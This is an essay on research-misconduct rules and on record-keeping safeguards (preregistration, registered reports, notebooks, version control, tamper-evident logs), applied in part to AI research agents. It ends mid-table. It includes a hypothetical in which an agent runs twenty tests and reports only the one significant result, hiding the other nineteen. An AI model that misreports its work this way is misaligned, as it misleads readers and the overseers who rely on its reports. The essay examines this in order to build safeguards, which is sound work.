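# Preregistration, audit trails and provenance logs as safeguards for AI-run experiments

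## What counts as falsification, and what five kinds of record are for

Scientists record their experiments partly for themselves and partly so that other people can check a published account against what happened. The paper alone is a weak basis for that check, because its authors decide what goes into it. Other records limit that freedom. A preregistration is a dated plan that researchers file before they collect or see the data. An audit trail shows who created, changed or deleted data, and when. A provenance log links a reported number to the data, code and run that produced it.

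People designed these safeguards for human researchers. AI research agents now do some of the same work. These agents are language models that use tools such as a code interpreter to plan, run and report experiments with little human direction. An agent can try dozens of versions of an experiment overnight and write a paper about one of them. Whether that is misconduct, and whose, depends first on how misconduct is defined.

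### The federal definition

US law defines research misconduct in Part 93 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The current text comes from the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services' *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024). It applies to biomedical and behavioral research for which someone has received or requested funding from the Public Health Service, a group of federal agencies that includes the National Institutes of Health. The revision took effect on January 1, 2025, and institutions must follow it for allegations received on or after January 1, 2026.

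Misconduct under this rule means fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Fabrication is making up data or results and reporting them. Falsification includes manipulating materials, equipment or processes, and changing or "omitting data or results" so that the research record misrepresents the research.

The word "omitting" means that a researcher can falsify research without writing down a false number. Suppose a biologist tests a drug on six plates of cells, drops the two that showed no effect, and describes the other four as the whole experiment. Every reading in the paper is genuine, but the account is false. Yet every paper leaves something out, if only crashed jobs and botched calibrations, and nobody thinks that is falsification. An omission is falsification when the remaining account no longer represents the research. Post-hoc selection, which means choosing which analysis or run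 to report after seeing the results, may or may not be falsification, depending largely on what the paper leads readers to believe about the runs it leaves out.

The rule's examples of a "research record" include journal articles as well as raw data and laboratory notebooks. A scientist with a misleading article and a scrupulous notebook might therefore argue that the record as a whole is accurate, but this argument seems weak. It would let researchers publish almost anything as long as they kept accurate unpublished records, and the ban on omission would then prohibit very little.

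Selective reporting is not automatically misconduct, though. During the revision, some commenters asked the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services to add "questionable research practices" to the definition, a loose category that includes trying several analyses and reporting the most flattering. The Department declined and kept a definition that matches the government-wide policy of 2000. A finding of misconduct also requires a significant departure from the accepted practices of the relevant research community. The rule bases those practices on professional codes and norms across the whole community of researchers who apply for and receive this funding, so one laboratory's bad habits would not excuse selective reporting. But where most of a field reports only its best run, an investigator will struggle to show a departure.

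Much AI-run research receives no Public Health Service funding, so Part 93 does not cover it. The definition of falsification is still useful there because it clearly describes the act that a good record should expose.

### Intent, recklessness and honest error

A finding requires proof that the person departed from accepted practice and acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The regulations, as published in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition, require the institution or the Department to prove this by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely true than not.

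The 2005 version of the rule did not define the three mental states. Now a person acts intentionally if they aim to carry out the act, knowingly if they are aware of it, and recklessly if they know of a risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism and are indifferent to it. The Office of Research Integrity, which oversees these cases, warns in its *Guidance on State of Mind* (2026) that departing from accepted practice does not by itself establish recklessness. It is also not enough that a researcher should have taken more care, unless they knew of the risk in the particular circumstances, so carelessness alone is not misconduct.

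Investigators can't observe a state of mind directly, so they infer it from records. The Office of Research Integrity points them to emails from the time, computer drives and their metadata, and successive versions of manuscripts and figures. Patterns such as falsifications that all favor one hypothesis, or changes that follow a referee's complaint, support a finding that someone acted intentionally and knowingly.

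Honest error and differences of opinion fall outside the definition of misconduct. The Department proposed a definition of honest error but dropped it because most of the commenters who discussed it thought it unnecessary. The Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025) partly fills the gap by advising committees to ask whether the mistake is scientifically plausible, whether it happened once or forms part of a pattern, and whether the researcher took reasonable steps to correct the data. Where there are many alleged errors, a committee can check whether most of them moved the data toward the hypothesis. This check is simple and rather powerful, since there is no particular reason for honest mistakes to favor the hypothesis, but it requires the original data because a committee cannot tell from the published paper alone which way the errors moved the data.

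### When the records are missing

Under the earlier rule, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), the absence of adequate records could itself count as evidence of misconduct. For this to apply, the institution had to show that the researcher intentionally, knowingly or recklessly destroyed the records, failed to keep them when they had the chance, or failed to produce them promptly, and that this departed significantly from accepted practice.

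The current text describes two narrower situations. Destroying records is evidence of misconduct if the institution shows that the respondent (the accused) destroyed them intentionally or knowingly after learning of the allegations. Failing to provide records is evidence of misconduct if the respondent claims to have them but refuses to hand them over. The law firm Hinckley Allen's *ORI Issues Final Revisions to 2005 PHS Research Misconduct Regulations* interprets the change as a shift in focus from whether data are available to how the respondent behaved. The U.S. Department of Health and Human Services notes in its commentary that institutions may still draw an adverse inference from other facts where appropriate.

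Still, a researcher who never kept a log is better off under the new wording than under the old, because neither of the two listed situations covers someone who had no records to destroy and claims to have none. If a journal or funder wants a record of every run, it has to ask for one before the work starts, because the misconduct rule will do little to produce one afterwards. It should also ask researchers to keep the record for a long time, because the rule covers misconduct up to six years before an allegation, and further back if the researcher continues to use or cite the suspect work.

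### A rule for people, and what an agent leaves behind

The current rule was written with human beings in mind. It defines a respondent as "the individual" against whom someone makes an allegation. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) used "the person", a term the current rule defines broadly enough to include corporations. An investigation report that recommends a finding of misconduct must name the individuals who committed it. An AI agent cannot fill that role, and on a natural reading neither can the company that built it.

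Whoever used the agent is therefore responsible. The policy in the University of Oregon's *Allegations of Research Misconduct/Research Integrity* covers misconduct that an individual commits directly or through other people, entities or tools, including AI-based ones. The Office of Research Integrity added a document on generative AI to its *Guidance Documents* on August 14, 2026. According to the consultancy Ankura's *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI's New AI Guidance*, the document creates no separate category of AI misconduct and does not change the legal standard. Disclosing the use of AI may strengthen a researcher's defense but does not rule out a finding of misconduct. Failing to disclose the use of AI to generate or process data, or describing it inaccurately, may raise concerns about fabrication or falsification.

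This arrangement works poorly when the agent is the one omitting results. Suppose a scientist publishes an agent's paper without knowing that the agent discarded most of its runs. The scientist did not omit them intentionally or knowingly, so a finding of misconduct would have to rest on recklessness, which requires that the scientist knew there was a risk. Ignorance of that risk should become harder to claim as evidence about agents' habits accumulates, but for now a paper can badly misrepresent an experiment without anyone having committed misconduct. Whether an agent's own logs could show something like intent is a harder question, but the answer would not matter under Part 93.

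Agents are easier to scrutinize than people in one way, because they work by issuing commands to a computer and software can record each step as it happens. A chemist who throws away a failed trial leaves no sign of it unless she writes it down. The record of an agent's steps is called a run log, or trace, and contains the sequence of commands, code, outputs and messages. Other records of the run include the operator's instructions, scripts, data files, intermediate results and drafts.

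These records help only if someone turns on logging, keeps the files, and stores them where the agent cannot edit them. Ankura notes that the new federal guidance does not specify which AI-generated materials institutions should retain, and that the evidence may be scattered across personal devices, outside platforms and short-lived chat histories. The firm advises institutions to decide in advance when to preserve prompts, outputs, uploaded materials, model information and intermediate files.

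### Five kinds of record

| Record | When it comes into being | Who writes it | What it should expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preregistration | Before anyone collects or sees the data | The researcher or agent | Hypotheses and analyses chosen after the results came in |
| Registered report | Plan before the results exist, full paper after | The researcher, under review by a journal | Departures from the agreed plan; buried null results |
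| Laboratory notebook | During the work | Whoever does the experiment | Trials missing from the paper; data with no experiment behind them |
| Version control | At each saved change | The researcher or agent, with software storing the differences | Code, data or text altered once the results were known |
| Tamper-evident log | As each step runs | Software, ideally outside the experimenter's control | Later edits to, or deletions from, the record of runs |

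A preregistration is more useful when it is detailed. *Preregistration*, a guide for users of the public registry OSF, says that a sparse outline may make a study easier to find but do little to help readers judge its claims. A fuller plan includes a decision rule, which states what results will count as support for the hypothesis. The Center for Open Science's *Future-proof your research. Preregister your next study* suggests if-then rules, such as a fallback test if the data are not normally distributed. Researchers may depart from the plan if they document the changes and label unplanned analyses as such.

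Registries are designed to make plans hard to lose. On OSF, a researcher can keep a plan private for up to four years before it becomes public, and withdrawing a plan leaves a public notice. Registries are less able to show that a plan was written before the results were known. When the data already exist, the Center for Open Science asks registrants to certify what they have and have not seen, and for most purposes it has to trust their answer. If an experiment takes a computer only ten minutes, the date stamp on the plan does not establish that nobody ran the experiment before registering it.

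Under the *Registered Reports Guidelines*, outside reviewers assess the study plan at Stage 1, and the journal rejects it or accepts it in principle. If it is accepted, the researchers carry out the study exactly as agreed, post their raw data, digital materials and laboratory log publicly, and submit the finished paper at Stage 2. The journal publishes the paper whatever the results, subject to quality checks and a sensible interpretation. This makes a null result harder to hide and removes much of the motive for hiding it.

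The laboratory notebook, the oldest of the five, is a dated account of what the experimenter did, failures included. Version control keeps a similar record for files. A program such as Git stores successive states of a project, with the time, the author's name and the exact changes between states. It records only the states that someone chooses to save, and the owner of a project can usually rewrite its history.

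Tamper-evident logs address that last problem. People can still alter them, but an inspection will reveal the alteration, typically because each entry carries a code computed from the entry before it. The official file of the Code of Federal Regulations has a similar safeguard, a digitally signed statement in which the Government Publishing Office attests that nobody has altered the document since its release. This protects readers against a doctored copy, but not against a mistake that was already in the text when the Office signed it. Similarly, a tamper-evident log doesn't protect against an entry that was wrong when it was recorded.

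### Twenty tests, one paper

Suppose an agent must find a change to a training recipe that makes a model more accurate. It tests twenty changes separately, all of which have no effect on accuracy, and computes a p-value for each. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the change has no effect. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

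When there is no effect, a well-behaved test gives a p-value below 0.05 one time in twenty, and misses with probability 0.95. If the tests are independent, all twenty miss with probability 0.95 multiplied by itself twenty times, which is about 0.36. So the chance of at least one "discovery" is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

With fourteen tests, a false discovery is already more likely than not. It may not look marginal either, since the smallest of the twenty p-values has an 18% chance of falling below 0.01.

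The agent then writes up only the one of its twenty changes that "worked", with p = 0.03. Its paper can match, word for word, an honest paper whose author had one idea, tested it once and also got p = 0.03. Both papers can share their code and data, and anyone who reruns either analysis will get 0.03. But testing one useless idea produces a significant result 5% of the time, while testing twenty produces at least one 64% of the time. Statisticians can correct for this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. With a cutoff of 0.0025, the chance of any false discovery among the twenty drops back to about 5%, and p = 0.03 is far from significant. Readers can't make this correction, however, because the paper doesn't report how many tests the agent ran.

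Each of the five records could reveal the nineteen unreported tests. If the agent had preregistered all twenty, the missing results would be conspicuous. *Preregistration* tells researchers who plan to run 20 tests to report every one. Reviewers of a registered report would have agreed beforehand which tests counted and what threshold applied. A notebook or run log would contain all twenty runs, and a version history would show the script changing between them, if the agent saved each version. If someone deleted nineteen entries from the log, a tamper-evident log would show the deletion. Even a paper that reports every test can mislead readers. The Center for Open Science describes one that reports all 100 of its planned tests but discusses only the five that reached significance, about as many as chance alone would produce.

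The same paper may or may not count as falsification, depending on what the researcher knew and believed. If the researcher saw all twenty results, picked one, and let readers think it was the only test, there is a good case that they knowingly omitted results. If they sincerely believed the other nineteen runs were faulty, it may be honest error or a difference of opinion. If the agent made the selection unprompted and the researcher never looked, no one may be legally at fault.

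The nineteen missing results would help show which of these stories is true. Suppose exactly one of the twenty results was significant, and the researcher claims a clerical error dropped the others. An error that kept one result at random would have kept the significant one only one time in twenty.

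## Trial registers and registered reports in human research

Medical researchers have publicly registered their trials for more than two decades, and psychologists and economists have since adopted the practice. A fair amount of evidence now exists on how results differ when researchers commit to a plan in advance. Almost all of it compares registered studies with unregistered ones. Researchers were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so factors other than registration could explain some of the difference in results.

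### Heart trials before and after 2000

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large randomized trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all supported by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Investigators had registered all 25 of the trials published in 2000 or later on the public site ClinicalTrials.gov before publishing, but none of the 30 published earlier. Registering a trial means naming a primary outcome, the measure by which the investigators will judge the treatment.

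Of the 30 earlier trials, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 later ones (8%). The later rate is low even for very large trials. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 of 120 mega-trials (28%) significantly favored the treatment.

Kaplan and Irvin also found that in 12 of the 25 registered trials, the treatment significantly improved some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the investigators had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, they could have reported success in about half of the trials, close to the earlier rate.

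Kaplan and Irvin say that this before-and-after comparison can't establish cause. Over the same period, ordinary heart care improved, which leaves a new treatment less room to help, and the Institute became more involved in running the trials. Tougher comparisons don't explain the drop, since about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods. The choice of outcome doesn't seem to explain it either. Many of the early trials judged a treatment by weight, blood pressure or the state of an artery, which may be easier to change than the number of deaths. But among the listed trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, about half of the early ones found a benefit, compared with one of roughly twenty later ones.

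The timing of registration is a bigger problem. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if it was entered before publication, even if the trial had already started. Of the 25 registered trials on their list, 12 had funding before 1997, when Congress passed the law that created the registry. Those investigators cannot have registered before they began. Registering late may still constrain investigators who have not yet seen their results, or the registry may deserve less credit than it seems to from the raw numbers.

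### Comparing the register with the paper

A registry entry can expose a switched outcome only if someone compares it with the paper. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) made this comparison for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They took the outcomes that the investigators had specified before each trial began from the public protocol, or from the registry entry if there was no public protocol, and looked for each one in the paper. They did not count a change as an error if the paper declared it.

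Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had undeclared discrepancies. Investigators correctly reported 76% of their primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones. They also added 365 new outcomes, more than five per trial on average, without saying they were new.

The checking seems to have been accurate. Goldacre and colleagues posted all their coding sheets, and they know of two mistakes among 756 discrepancies, an error rate of 0.26%. The true rate may be higher, because this figure includes only the mistakes that somebody noticed. Checking each trial took between one and seven hours. The *New England Journal of Medicine* suggested that interested readers could make the comparison themselves, but few readers have that much time for each paper.

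Goldacre and colleagues counted departures from the plan but did not assess whether each one flattered the results, so their finding does not show that 87% of these trials misled anyone about a treatment. They cite an earlier review in which the typical study found a primary-outcome discrepancy in 31% of trials. In the eight studies that examined the effect on significance, switching favored significant results in half of the trials.

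The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* objected that planned outcomes sometimes turn out to be poor choices and that registry entries can be vague or out of date. The objection about registry entries has some merit, since for one trial the team found three different sets of outcomes in two registries and a protocol from the same period. The objection about poor choices is weaker, because all five journals were listed as endorsing reporting guidelines that allow investigators to change outcomes if they disclose the change. The registers made the switches easy to prove but did not prevent them, and the journals left most uncorrected.

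### Registration with and without an analysis plan

The American Economic Association's trial registry asks for a few basic facts and makes a detailed analysis plan optional. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, used this option to separate the effect of registering a trial from the effect of writing an analysis plan. They collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomized trials, published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021.

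One of their methods tests for p-hacking, which means adjusting or selecting analyses until a result becomes significant. They converted each result to a z-statistic, the size of the estimate divided by its standard error. A z-statistic above 1.96 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. If researchers push results past that threshold, there should be too many just above 1.96 and too few just below. A second method estimates how many times as likely a significant result is to be published as an insignificant one, where a ratio of 1 would mean no bias.

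| Trials | Articles | Publication odds of a significant result relative to an insignificant one |
|---|---|---|
| Not preregistered | 231 | 1.67 |
| Preregistered | 83 | 1.65 |
| Preregistered without an analysis plan | 39 | 2.09 |
| Preregistered with an analysis plan | 44 | 1.38 |

Registration alone made no visible difference by either method. Among registered trials, those with a plan had less publication bias, and the share of borderline results that fell just on the significant side was about 10 percentage points lower. The lack of a visible effect from registration alone makes sense because many entries specified little. Some named an outcome as broad as "health outcomes", which left researchers free to choose a specific measure later, and about a third of the estimates in preregistered papers used outcomes that the registration did not mention.

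The result about plans is promising but fragile. It rests on a comparison of 44 articles with 39, and Brodeur and colleagues describe it as exploratory. It also depends on the comparison group, because they found no significant difference in borderline results between trials with plans and trials that were not preregistered. Part of the contrast may therefore come from a problem with the trials registered without a plan, whose ratio of 2.09 is worse than that of the unregistered trials. Some authors may register only for appearances, a possibility that Brodeur and colleagues leave to future research. They also counted a trial as preregistered if its authors registered it before it ended, and only 29 articles would have qualified if the cutoff had been the start.

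They warn that the association between detailed plans and cleaner results could disappear if journals made plans compulsory. Economists who write detailed plans today do so by choice and may be more careful in general. Others might write them badly if required to.

Brodeur and colleagues filed an analysis plan for their own study. They still ask readers to treat the study as exploratory, because they had already gathered the test statistics and can't prove they filed the plan before analyzing them.

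### Registered reports

Registered reports add outside review and a promise of publication. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared all 71 registered reports they could find in psychology up to November 2018 with 152 ordinary papers, which they drew from a search of 633 journals for a phrase such as "test the hypothesis". They coded whether the results fully or partially supported the first hypothesis in each paper. The results did so in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

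Researchers chose which format to use, and they may prefer registered reports for ideas that they expect to fail. That could explain a low figure for registered reports. It is much harder to explain the 96% this way. Psychologists often aim for 80% power, meaning that a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists. If every hypothesis in the ordinary papers had been true and every study had reached that power, about 80% of the results would have been positive. The 44% needs no such luck. If a share *q* of the hypotheses is true, and false ones come out significant 5% of the time, then

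0.80*q* + 0.05(1 − *q*) = 0.44,

which gives *q* ≈ 0.52. So a literature in which about half the ideas are right would look like the registered reports, and no mix of right and wrong ideas would look like the ordinary papers, unless their studies were far more powerful than usual. Counting partial support as support loosens this ceiling somewhat, since a hypothesis with several tests has several chances to succeed.

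Weak studies are unlikely to explain the many null results in registered reports. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes an experiment in which 353 researchers rated registered reports and ordinary papers on 19 criteria, and the ordinary papers did not score higher on any of them.

Parapsychology is a useful test of these safeguards because most scientists doubt that psychic abilities exist, and if they are right, nearly every positive result in the field is false. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, describe a prototype of the registered report that a parapsychology journal introduced in the 1970s. In papers published under this format, 8.4% of results were significant, compared with 28.4% in the journal's other papers. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, studied a registry at the University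 of Edinburgh that opened in 2012. Its administrators review each plan for a confirmatory study and ask for revisions to almost all of them, and researchers cannot withdraw a plan once testing begins. Researchers found support for 16 of the 100 hypotheses registered there, compared with 95 of 204 (46.6%) in unregistered experiments from the same journals.

Watt helped to found the registry, and the two groups of studies may differ in quality or statistical power, but the drop is large. The 16% rate is also well above the 5% or so expected if there are no psychic effects. Thirteen registered studies were discontinued or have not yet reported, but even if all of them had come out null, the rate would still be around 12%. Something other than flexible analysis is probably producing positive results, such as poor randomization or subjects picking up ordinary sensory cues, and reviewing a plan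 in advance does not rule out these problems.

Plans that nobody reviews have a weaker record. Van den Akker and colleagues, in *Preregistration in practice*, examined psychology studies with only a plan posted on a registry. According to Wiseman and Watt, about 68% of results were positive in these studies and in comparable ones without a plan. Wiseman and Watt suspect that registries work only when someone scrutinizes the plans and researchers can't hide them afterwards. Their explanation fits the economics data, though both sets of studies are self-selected.

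### The Protzko retraction

In November 2023, Protzko and colleagues published a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* that appeared to show these reforms working. According to a *Science* news story reposted to a statistics mailing list, they reported that 16 new findings in social and behavioral science had replicated 86% of the time, compared with 30% to 70% in earlier projects. They credited preregistration, large samples and open methods. The Center for Open Science, whose executive director co-wrote the paper, announced it in a post called *the reforms are working*.

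The paper stated that the authors had preregistered all their confirmatory tests, replications and analyses, and it linked to the project's files on OSF. Two critics, Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer, followed the link and explain in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* (2024) that the project originally set out to study the "decline effect", the idea that findings fade as scientists keep investigating them, and not replicability. The plan included neither a comparison between replicability and rigorous methods nor a way to measure replicability.

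In *of course its preregistered just give me a sec*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2023) used the files' dates to reconstruct the sequence. A plan from 2018 described an analysis that ended up in the paper's appendix. A document from 2019 described exploratory analyses that did not appear in the paper. The notebooks with the paper's main results appeared about a year later, and no earlier file described the analyses in them.

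The missing plan mattered because the 86% depended on how Protzko and colleagues defined a successful replication. They counted a replication as a success if it was significant in the predicted direction, and they included attempts by the laboratory that had made the original discovery. Other definitions were possible, and without a plan, readers can't tell whether the team chose this one before or after seeing the result.

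The editors posted a warning on the paper in December 2023, and the journal retracted it in September 2024 (UNSW Business School, *Retracted by Nature Human Behavior*, 2024). The retraction notice cites the false statements about preregistration, the choice of outcome measures "with knowledge of the data", and incomplete reporting (quoted in Hullman, *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, 2024). Hullman, a reviewer in the journal's investigation, looked for the preregistrations the paper claimed for its pilot studies and found only a handful.

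The authors' account is milder. When Bak-Coleman first wrote to them, they replied promptly and thought the plan might be somewhere in their documentation. BoingBoing (2024), quoting *Science*, reports that after the retraction they said they would correct the inaccuracies and consider the other criticisms in a revised paper, which the journal had invited them to submit. In a comment under Hullman's second post, one of the critics rejected the idea that this was just an embarrassing mistake and said the editors had only left open the possibility of a new paper. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who runs the blog, commented that many published papers have similar faults and that journals almost never retract them. He thought this paper had faced a higher standard than most, though he did not think the retraction was wrong.

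The time stamps could show that no plan for the main analysis was on file, but not why the authors said there was one. They were available before publication, yet the claim still passed peer review. Hullman suspects that the authors' reputations made reviewers less inclined to check.

It is therefore still unclear whether preregistration makes findings more likely to replicate. The newer *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) retested 274 positive claims from 164 papers and found that about half held up. This is a useful baseline, but it doesn't show how the same claims would have fared with preregistration.

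### Can researchers hack a study before they register it?

Data Colada, a research-methods blog that one of Protzko's coauthors helps to write, calls preregistration "the best and possibly only solution to p-hacking". The philosopher Mariusz Maziarz argues in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, written for a 2026 conference, that researchers could get around even a perfect plan through what he calls "pre-hacking".

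His first premise is that journals reward results that differ from published ones, including null results once a positive finding has become familiar. His second is that results depend on small choices of design and analysis. He cites a survey that identified nearly 7,000 ways to analyze a brain-imaging experiment, with substantially different outcomes. Experienced researchers have some sense of which choices favor which results, so they can pick a favorable design and then preregister it in good faith. A drug company might enroll only the patients most likely to benefit, or compare its drug with a plain sugar pill instead of a placebo that mimics the drug's side effects. Patients who notice side effects may then guess that they are on the real treatment and report feeling better. If every team in a field does this, the journals fill with rigorous studies that contradict one another.

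Maziarz is right that a registry can't stop researchers from choosing a convenient question, but calling this p-hacking blurs an important difference. If a treatment does nothing under any design, a researcher who commits to one test in advance still has a 5% chance of a false positive, whichever test they choose. Twenty such teams would produce one false positive on average, and if all twenty registered their studies, readers could count them and correct for the number of tests, which the secretive agent's paper in the previous section prevented. Maziarz replies that counting won't help where designs give different answers. In that case, though, each result may be true of its own design. If a drug beats a sugar pill but ties with an active placebo, both results are correct, and the mistake is to describe the first as proof that the drug works. Readers can at least learn from the registry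 entry which placebo the company used.

The available results suggest that researchers are not very good at choosing plans that will produce positive results. If they were, and if they mostly wanted positive results, they would have found support for more than 44% of the hypotheses in registered reports, and more than 2 of the 25 later heart trials would have succeeded. This does not refute Maziarz, because in his account researchers sometimes want a null result, but it does count against the simpler fear that researchers can usually get whatever positive result they like by choosing the right plan.

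Maziarz does not discuss the cruder trick of running an experiment in secret before registering it. Human studies offer some protection because they are expensive and new participants bring new chance variation. Suppose a psychologist secretly tests twenty useless ideas, registers the one that worked, and repeats it on new people. The repeat has only a 5% chance of succeeding. A computer experiment may offer no such protection. A second run with the same data, code and random seed (the number that fixes a program's "random" choices) can reproduce the first, so the registered prediction is certain to come true. A plan is more convincing if it depends on something nobody could have tested yet, such as data that do not exist or an unreleased AI model.

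### Why registered reports are rare in AI research

AI researchers have largely ignored registered reports. Some years ago, the computer scientist Odd Erik Gundersen checked the twenty highest-ranked AI journals and found that none offered the format, although eighteen encouraged authors to share code and data. At the time, more than 250 journals in other fields accepted registered reports. He also searched *Royal Society Open Science*, a general journal that published them, and found none on AI.

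In a survey, Gundersen and a colleague found that 81% of papers at the top AI conferences were experimental. But much of that work is exploratory, and a researcher tinkering with a system to see what happens has no hypothesis for reviewers to approve. Registered reports suit the later stage, when someone claims that one method is better than another.

The publishing calendar is a harder obstacle to overcome. AI researchers publish mainly at annual conferences, which usually have one deadline and one round of review, while a registered report needs two rounds. Gundersen considers conferences with several review cycles a year, where authors could submit the plan in one cycle and the results in a later one. But he points out that some authors would not finish in time, leaving the conference with an accepted plan and no results. He thinks journals suit the format better.

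Reviewing the plan also delays publication, and researchers get credit for a new idea by publishing it first. Coding agents make this trade-off worse because they can write an analysis plan in moments, but human reviewers still need time to read it. A two-month review adds little to a heart trial that runs for years, but it would take up most of a project whose experiments an agent could finish overnight. A rival who skipped the review could publish first.

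## Laboratory notebooks and drug-factory audit trails as evidence

Investigators need records from the work itself to find out what researchers did, because a plan filed in advance shows only what they meant to do. Investigators have used such records as evidence against scientists and drug companies for decades, with uneven results.

### The Imanishi-Kari notebook

In April 1986 the journal *Cell* published a paper reporting that a gene inserted into mice changed which antibodies the animals made from their own genes. Its authors included Thereza Imanishi-Kari, who ran a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and the Nobel laureate David Baltimore. The next month Margot O'Toole, a postdoctoral researcher in Imanishi-Kari's laboratory, came across 17 notebook pages that seemed to contradict the paper. Scientists at Tufts University and MIT and a panel for the National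 Institutes of Health looked into her concerns. They found errors, some serious enough to need published corrections, but no misconduct.

A congressional subcommittee then asked the US Secret Service to examine the notebooks. The Service's document examiners normally handle items such as forged currency and false identity papers. In 1994 the Office of Research Integrity charged Imanishi-Kari with deliberately fabricating and falsifying data, and proposed barring her from federal grants and contracts for ten years. The HHS Departmental Appeals Board reviewed the evidence in detail in its ruling on her appeal, *Thereza Imanishi-Kari, Ph.D., DAB No. 1582* (1996).

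The main evidence in the case was a looseleaf notebook known as I-1. Many of its pages held strips of paper tape from gamma counters, machines that measure the radioactivity of samples and print the counts. The examiners accepted that the tapes were genuine printouts but concluded that they were older than the dates on the pages. Some pages dated 1985 carried greenish tapes, while the other MIT notebooks they examined contained no green tape dated later than January 1984. The type and ink on the green tapes also matched tapes from earlier years better than tapes from 1985. The Office of Research Integrity treated the mismatch in dates as evidence of fabrication.

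Other pages were dated 1984, but their paper and ballpoint ink were the same kinds used on pages from 1986. The examiners also found faint dents in these pages, left by writing on sheets that had been on top of them. From the dents they inferred that Imanishi-Kari had written pages dated 1986 before pages dated 1984. If so, she wrote part of the notebook after the research paper came out.

The appeal panel, made up of two board members and an independent virologist, held a six-week hearing and collected more than 70 original notebooks. In June 1996 it found that the Office of Research Integrity had proved none of its charges.

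The panel's main objection was that the examiners had mistaken I-1 for a diary that Imanishi-Kari filled in as she went along. She kept her tapes loose or in folders, often undated, and pasted them onto pages much later, sometimes because she could no longer stand the mess in her office. Many of the dates were her later estimates. She put I-1 together only in 1988, after Congress subpoenaed her data and a lawyer suggested using binders. Given these habits, a page dated 1984 but written in 1986 is not very suspicious, and the counts on it could still come from 1984. The Secret Service's own records had similar faults. One examiner relied partly on notes that he called "cryptic", and many of the plates from the ink tests had broken or faded.

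The examiners found no other green tapes from 1985 in the about 60 notebooks they eventually had for comparison. This proved little, because many researchers had taken their notebooks when they left MIT or had thrown their tapes away. Staff also swapped broken printers without recording it, and anyone could put a half-used roll of green paper back into a machine.

The examiners conceded that no single test settled the matter and relied on the agreement among them. The panel answered that tests that are insignificant alone do not necessarily become significant together. This seems right here, though weak evidence can add up. Five independent clues, each twice as likely if a notebook is fraudulent as if it is honest, together favor fraud by a factor of 2⁵ = 32. But clues that are equally likely either way add nothing, and most of the examiners' clues were nearly so once the panel accepted Imanishi-Kari's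 account of how she worked.

The Office of Research Integrity also presented statistical tests suggesting that some of the counts lacked the randomness of real data. The panel replied that the office had not shown that real data from these experiments would have that randomness. One of the office's own statisticians testified that he would not infer fabrication from the numbers alone. The panel also found it odd that a forger would invent results that were messy, sometimes bizarre, and mostly absent from the paper.

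None of this proved that the data were genuine. The panel said that no hearing could completely rule out improper action. Some records were missing, including the raw counts behind several points in one of the paper's central figures. The panel did not hold the missing counts against Imanishi-Kari, because nobody had shown that the standards of the time required her to keep them.

A notebook is therefore weak evidence for either side if its author can write, date and rearrange it at will. I-1 was not enough to convict Imanishi-Kari or to clear her quickly, and the dispute lasted ten years. A notebook that an AI agent keeps about its own work has the same weakness unless there is something else to compare it with. For I-1, a logbook for the gamma counters would have settled much of the argument about dates, but MIT kept none in 1986.

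### Francesca Gino's data files

The people who investigated Francesca Gino, a Harvard Business School professor who studied dishonesty, had better material. In 2021 the three researchers who write the blog Data Colada sent Harvard a report alleging fraud in four of her papers. Earlier copies of the data existed for all four studies. The files also contained metadata, information that software automatically stores about a file.

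The first study, published in 2012, tested whether people cheat less if they sign an honesty pledge at the top of a form instead of the bottom. The study's spreadsheet listed the 101 participants by experimental group and then by number, but a few rows were out of order. In *Data Falsificada (Part 1)*, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2023) traced where some of these rows had come from using calcChain, a file inside the Excel file that lists the order in which Excel calculates formulas. If someone moves a row, its formulas keep their old place in this list.

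Participant 7, for instance, was in the group that signed at the bottom, but in calcChain that row's formula came between those of participants 3 and 10 in the control group, which is where it would be if the row had started in the control group and someone had later moved it. The eight suspicious rows that Uri and colleagues analyzed were all among the most extreme in their groups, and all favored the hypothesis. However, one row had apparently moved without changing groups, and they say they cannot account for every odd pattern in calcChain.

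Harvard could check these suspicions because it had a copy of the data from a research assistant. According to Uri, Joe and Leif (2023), in *Exhibits 3, 4, and 5*, a forensic firm hired by Harvard matched 90 of the 101 published rows to the assistant's file by participant number and group. The blog had flagged eight participants, and all eight were among the 11 rows that did not match. Eight rows chosen at random would all fall among those 11 about once in a billion tries. The blog's method raised no false alarms, at least in this study, but it missed most of the modified responses, since the firm reported that 52% of the responses contained entries modified without apparent cause.

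The firm compared earlier data with the published data for all four studies. For two of them, it used the original files from Qualtrics, the online platform that collected the participants' answers.

| Study | Earlier data | What the firm found |
|---|---|---|
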